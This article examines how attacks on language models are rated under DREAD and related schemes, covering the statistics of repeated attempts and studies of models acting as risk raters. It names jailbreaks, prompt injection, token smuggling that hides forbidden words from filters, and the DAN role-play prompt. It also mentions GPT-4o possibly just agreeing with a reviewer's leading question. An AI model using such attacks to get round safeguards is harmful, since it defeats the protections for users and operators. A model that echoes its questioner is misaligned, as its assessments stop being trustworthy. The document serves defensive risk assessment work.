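| 2.5 | Exposure of non-sensitive data | Extremely difficult or impossible | One person |
| 5 | Biased or misleading output | Several steps and in-depth knowledge of the model | A group |
| 7.5 | Disclosure of personal information | Several steps but no inside knowledge | Administrators or senior managers |
| 10 | Disrupted operations, financial loss or disinformation | A single step, or no inside knowledge | Everyone |

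The averages range from 5.5 to 9.0, with 4 attacks rated critical, 32 high, 14 medium and none low. The four critical attacks, all scoring 9.0, are adversarial prompts, direct prompt injection, multi-step jailbreaks and token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words so that a filter misses them.

Defining the levels helps, but the definitions overlap. An attack that takes several steps and needs no inside knowledge fits both 7.5 and 10 for reproducibility. Multi-step jailbreaks got a 10. With a 7.5, their average score would be 8.5, and they would be rated high instead of critical.

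The ratings also repeat an old fault of DREAD, which is that averaging can rank a minor attack above a far more damaging one. Attribute inference, which works out someone's personal characteristics from a model's replies, scores 2.5 for damage and 10 for everything else, so it averages 8.5. Ransomware scores 10 for damage and affected users but averages only 7.0. Zahid and colleagues suggest that ransomware would rise to 9.5 if criminals could rent ready-made tools, because its reproducibility would go from 5 to 10. That change alone raises the average only to 8.0. But rented tools should also make the attack easier to launch, and a 10 for exploitability would bring the average to 9.0, which is high enough to rate as critical.

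Reproducibility and exploitability appear to be related in the team's scores, although the researchers chose DREAD partly because they considered its factors independent. They gave the two factors the same score for 33 of the 50 attacks, when chance would produce about 17 matches given how often they used each score. Their definitions of both factors depend on how much skill or inside knowledge an attacker needs, so an attack that requires little of either tends to gain points on both factors.

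They say openly that the scores are subjective and that other experts would probably score differently. One attack that appears in both studies shows by how much. "Do anything now", or DAN, is a prompt that asks a chatbot to play a character with no rules:

| Study | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 attacks | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7.2 |
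| Education | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 8.0 |

The two teams' averages differ by less than a point, but their damage scores differ by three points and their discoverability scores by four. The different settings might explain the gap in damage but don't easily explain the gap in discoverability, since anyone can look the prompt up. Because the differences partly cancel out, a reader who saw only the averages would think the teams agreed fairly well.

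### When an attack succeeds only some of the time

DREAD's reproducibility factor comes from ordinary software, where an attack that works once will usually work again under the same conditions. Attacks on language models are less predictable. On the 2003 scale, an attack that works once in twenty tries would probably count as very difficult to repeat and score low. That score would understate the risk if the attacker can keep trying.

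As with the ten e-mails to Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz's chatbot, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries, each with probability *p*, is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an attack that works 5% of the time, fifty tries give 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

| Chance per try | 5 tries | 10 tries | 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 20% | 67% | 89% | Over 99.9% |

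Mansour Bahar and Wazan recommend adding success rates to future metrics for this reason, noting that repeated attempts can jailbreak a model even when a single query often fails. A team can do this within DREAD by scoring reproducibility as the chance that an attack succeeds at least once in the number of tries an attacker could make before being stopped. The score would then also reflect defences. If the shop blocked a customer after five suspicious e-mails, the attack with a 5% chance per e-mail would succeed 23% of the time instead of 92%.

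The independence assumption matters. Suppose one in ten assistants obeys a certain injected instruction half the time and the other nine never do. A tester who tries it once on each of many assistants will measure a success rate of 5%, but fifty tries against one randomly chosen assistant have only about a 10% chance of succeeding even once. To learn whether attempts are independent, the tester has to repeat the attack on the same system. Attackers can also vary their wording, so the tester should try different versions.

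*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) gives an idea of how many repeats a test needs. The researchers ran language models as attackers 400 times against one unchanging target. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited it in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. At GPT-4o-mini's rate, at least one of three independent runs would succeed about 91% of the time. The first exploit took about 30 seconds, so repeating an attack takes little time. Errors from an overloaded service cut short 39 of the 100 runs with Claude, and a tester who counted those as failed attacks would underestimate the danger.

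The researchers recommend at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. That is usually enough to distinguish an attack with a 56% success rate from one with an 85% success rate, but not to rule out that an attack occasionally works. An attack that works 5% of the time would fail in all 30 runs about one time in five.

If an assistant can reveal an administrator's password, the attacker needs it to happen only once, so the chance of at least one success is the right figure. The refund fraud pays about $100 each time, so the team should instead estimate the expected number of successes, which is the number of tries times the chance per try. At a 5% success rate, criminals would have to send about 30,000 e-mails to get the 1,500 refunds in the shop's estimate, and somebody would probably notice.

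### Language models as raters

Mansour Bahar and Wazan used language models to score 56 attacks under four schemes because the task would take experts a long time. They first checked the method on nine known software flaws that already had official ratings. The models' combined CVSS answers completely matched the official ones for seven flaws, but their SSVC answers completely matched for only one.

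The researchers attribute the differences mainly to changes since the official assessments. That could explain why the models downgraded exploitation from active to a public example for two flaws, but not why they rated the technical impact of three as partial when the official assessment rated it as total. The good CVSS result is also weaker than it looks, because the flaws date from 2014 to 2019 and the models may have seen the official scores in training. The check didn't cover DREAD.

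Pinto, Labaki and Miani compared models with people more directly in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026). They wrote an imaginary supplier's answers to 18 security questions, such as whether it keeps an inventory of its hardware. Fifty technology and security professionals rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Scout, ChatGPT 5 and DeepSeek V3.1 each rated the same answers on the same scale five times, in separate conversations.

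The models' average rating was 1.94, and the professionals' was 3.60. The two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.81, so the models and professionals mostly agreed about which answers were more worrying. Pinto and colleagues conclude that models systematically underestimate risk, but the supplier was imaginary, so there is no true risk to compare the ratings with, and the professionals may have been too cautious. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44, which is larger than the gap of 1.66 between their average and the models'. The correlation is with the average of 50 professionals, and a single professional would probably agree with that average less closely than 0.81 suggests.

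The gap between the professionals' ratings and the models' ratings varies, so adding 1.66 to every model rating wouldn't correct it. The professionals rated the supplier's hardware inventory and its staff training almost equally, at 3.7 and 3.8, while the models gave them 1.2 and 3.5 on average. The models also differed from each other, with ChatGPT averaging 2.92 and DeepSeek 1.50. The paper's text states that every model's ratings differed significantly from those of the less senior professionals, but its statistical table shows no significant difference for ChatGPT.

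All five models date from 2025 and have since had successors, but evidence on newer models comes from related tasks. In *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro graded several models' explanations of web attacks, including its own. Its total scores were within one point of two experts' average for 94.3% of the answers. However, agreement within a point is easy when nearly every answer gets almost the same mark, and the average marks were 4.7 from the model and 4.8 from the experts. The intraclass correlation, a stricter measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.49 between the model and the experts and 0.76 between the two experts.

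*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, similarly compares a model with three experts. The researchers claim only that the model preserves the order their analysis needs, not that it reproduces the experts' scores. In one of the two tasks, the model understated unsafe behaviour most in the cases the experts considered most severe. If the same happened with threat ratings, a fixed cut-off would miss some of the worst threats even if the ranking were roughly right.

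Nobody seems to have published a test of 2026 models as DREAD raters against a panel of experts.

### Repeated runs and earlier answers

A person may rate the same flaw differently the second time, as Wunder and colleagues found with CVSS, and so may a model. Pinto and colleagues report that their models were consistent from one conversation to the next, but they publish averages without the spread. Models are less consistent at some other security tasks. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model gave consistent results in three identical attempts to find known flaws in software, though Gemini came close. Finding flaws is different from rating them, but a tool that does both will rank a different list each time.

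In the study of 56 attacks, Perplexity rated one white-box jailbreak inconsistently. It gave the attack 8 out of 10 for loss of confidentiality under OWASP's method, but under CVSS it rated the attack as having no effect on confidentiality. The researchers had asked for the two ratings in separate conversations.

Keeping everything in one conversation creates the opposite problem, because earlier scores can bias later ones towards the same values. Llama gave identical DREAD scores to three black-box jailbreaks, and GPT-4o gave identical OWASP scores to its first two attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan suspected that the models were repeating earlier values, although the attacks may have been that similar. When they asked GPT-4o for "objective and distinct" evaluations, it changed several scores. That request is a problem in a study of how much scores vary, because it called for variation.

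The reviewers' other questions could be just as leading. When GPT-4o gave confidentiality as the only property affected by white-box jailbreaks, the reviewers asked whether, given how the attacks worked, they also targeted integrity. GPT-4o answered that they did. This answer may have corrected a real mistake, but a model that tends to agree with its questioner would have given the same one. The final scores therefore partly reflect the reviewers' opinions, and a reader can't tell how much.

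### Tools that write the whole threat model

Some tools use a language model to find threats as well as rate them. Grofsky (2025) built AegisShield, which produces STRIDE threats, attack trees and DREAD scores. He compared over 8,000 threats it generated with 243 that experts had written for 15 case studies. The generated threats were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and the tool matched 85.4% of them to a technique in MITRE ATT&CK. None of his three hypotheses concerned the DREAD scores, so the results don't show whether the tool ranks threats well.

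*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer, because the researchers graded how well models applied DREAD in security reports. GPT-5 mini wrote the best reports overall. But the researchers gave top marks for the rating section to assessments that were systematic, logical and well justified. Doug and Tina each gave a sensible reason for every score, so both could have earned top marks even though they disagreed widely.

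A model's written justification may not match its answer. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), some models that sorted threats into STRIDE categories invented categories that aren't in STRIDE, or chose one category and gave an explanation that supported another. Software can catch an invented category, but somebody has to read the explanation to catch a contradiction.

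Comparing a tool with experts is also limited because experts can be wrong. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers have typically validated threat modelling methods by comparing them with people, and instead uses applications with known vulnerabilities. A tester could also use such applications to check ratings, by measuring how often each attack works and what it exposes, then checking whether the threats with the highest scores did the most harm.

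Until someone does this, a team can treat a model as another rater of unknown reliability. The team should give the model a description of the system and a definition of each score, then have it rate every threat several times, each in a new conversation. It should save these first ratings before anyone questions them. If a threat scores 5 in one run and 8 in the next, a person should find out what assumptions led to each score, because averaging them to 6.5 would hide the disagreement.
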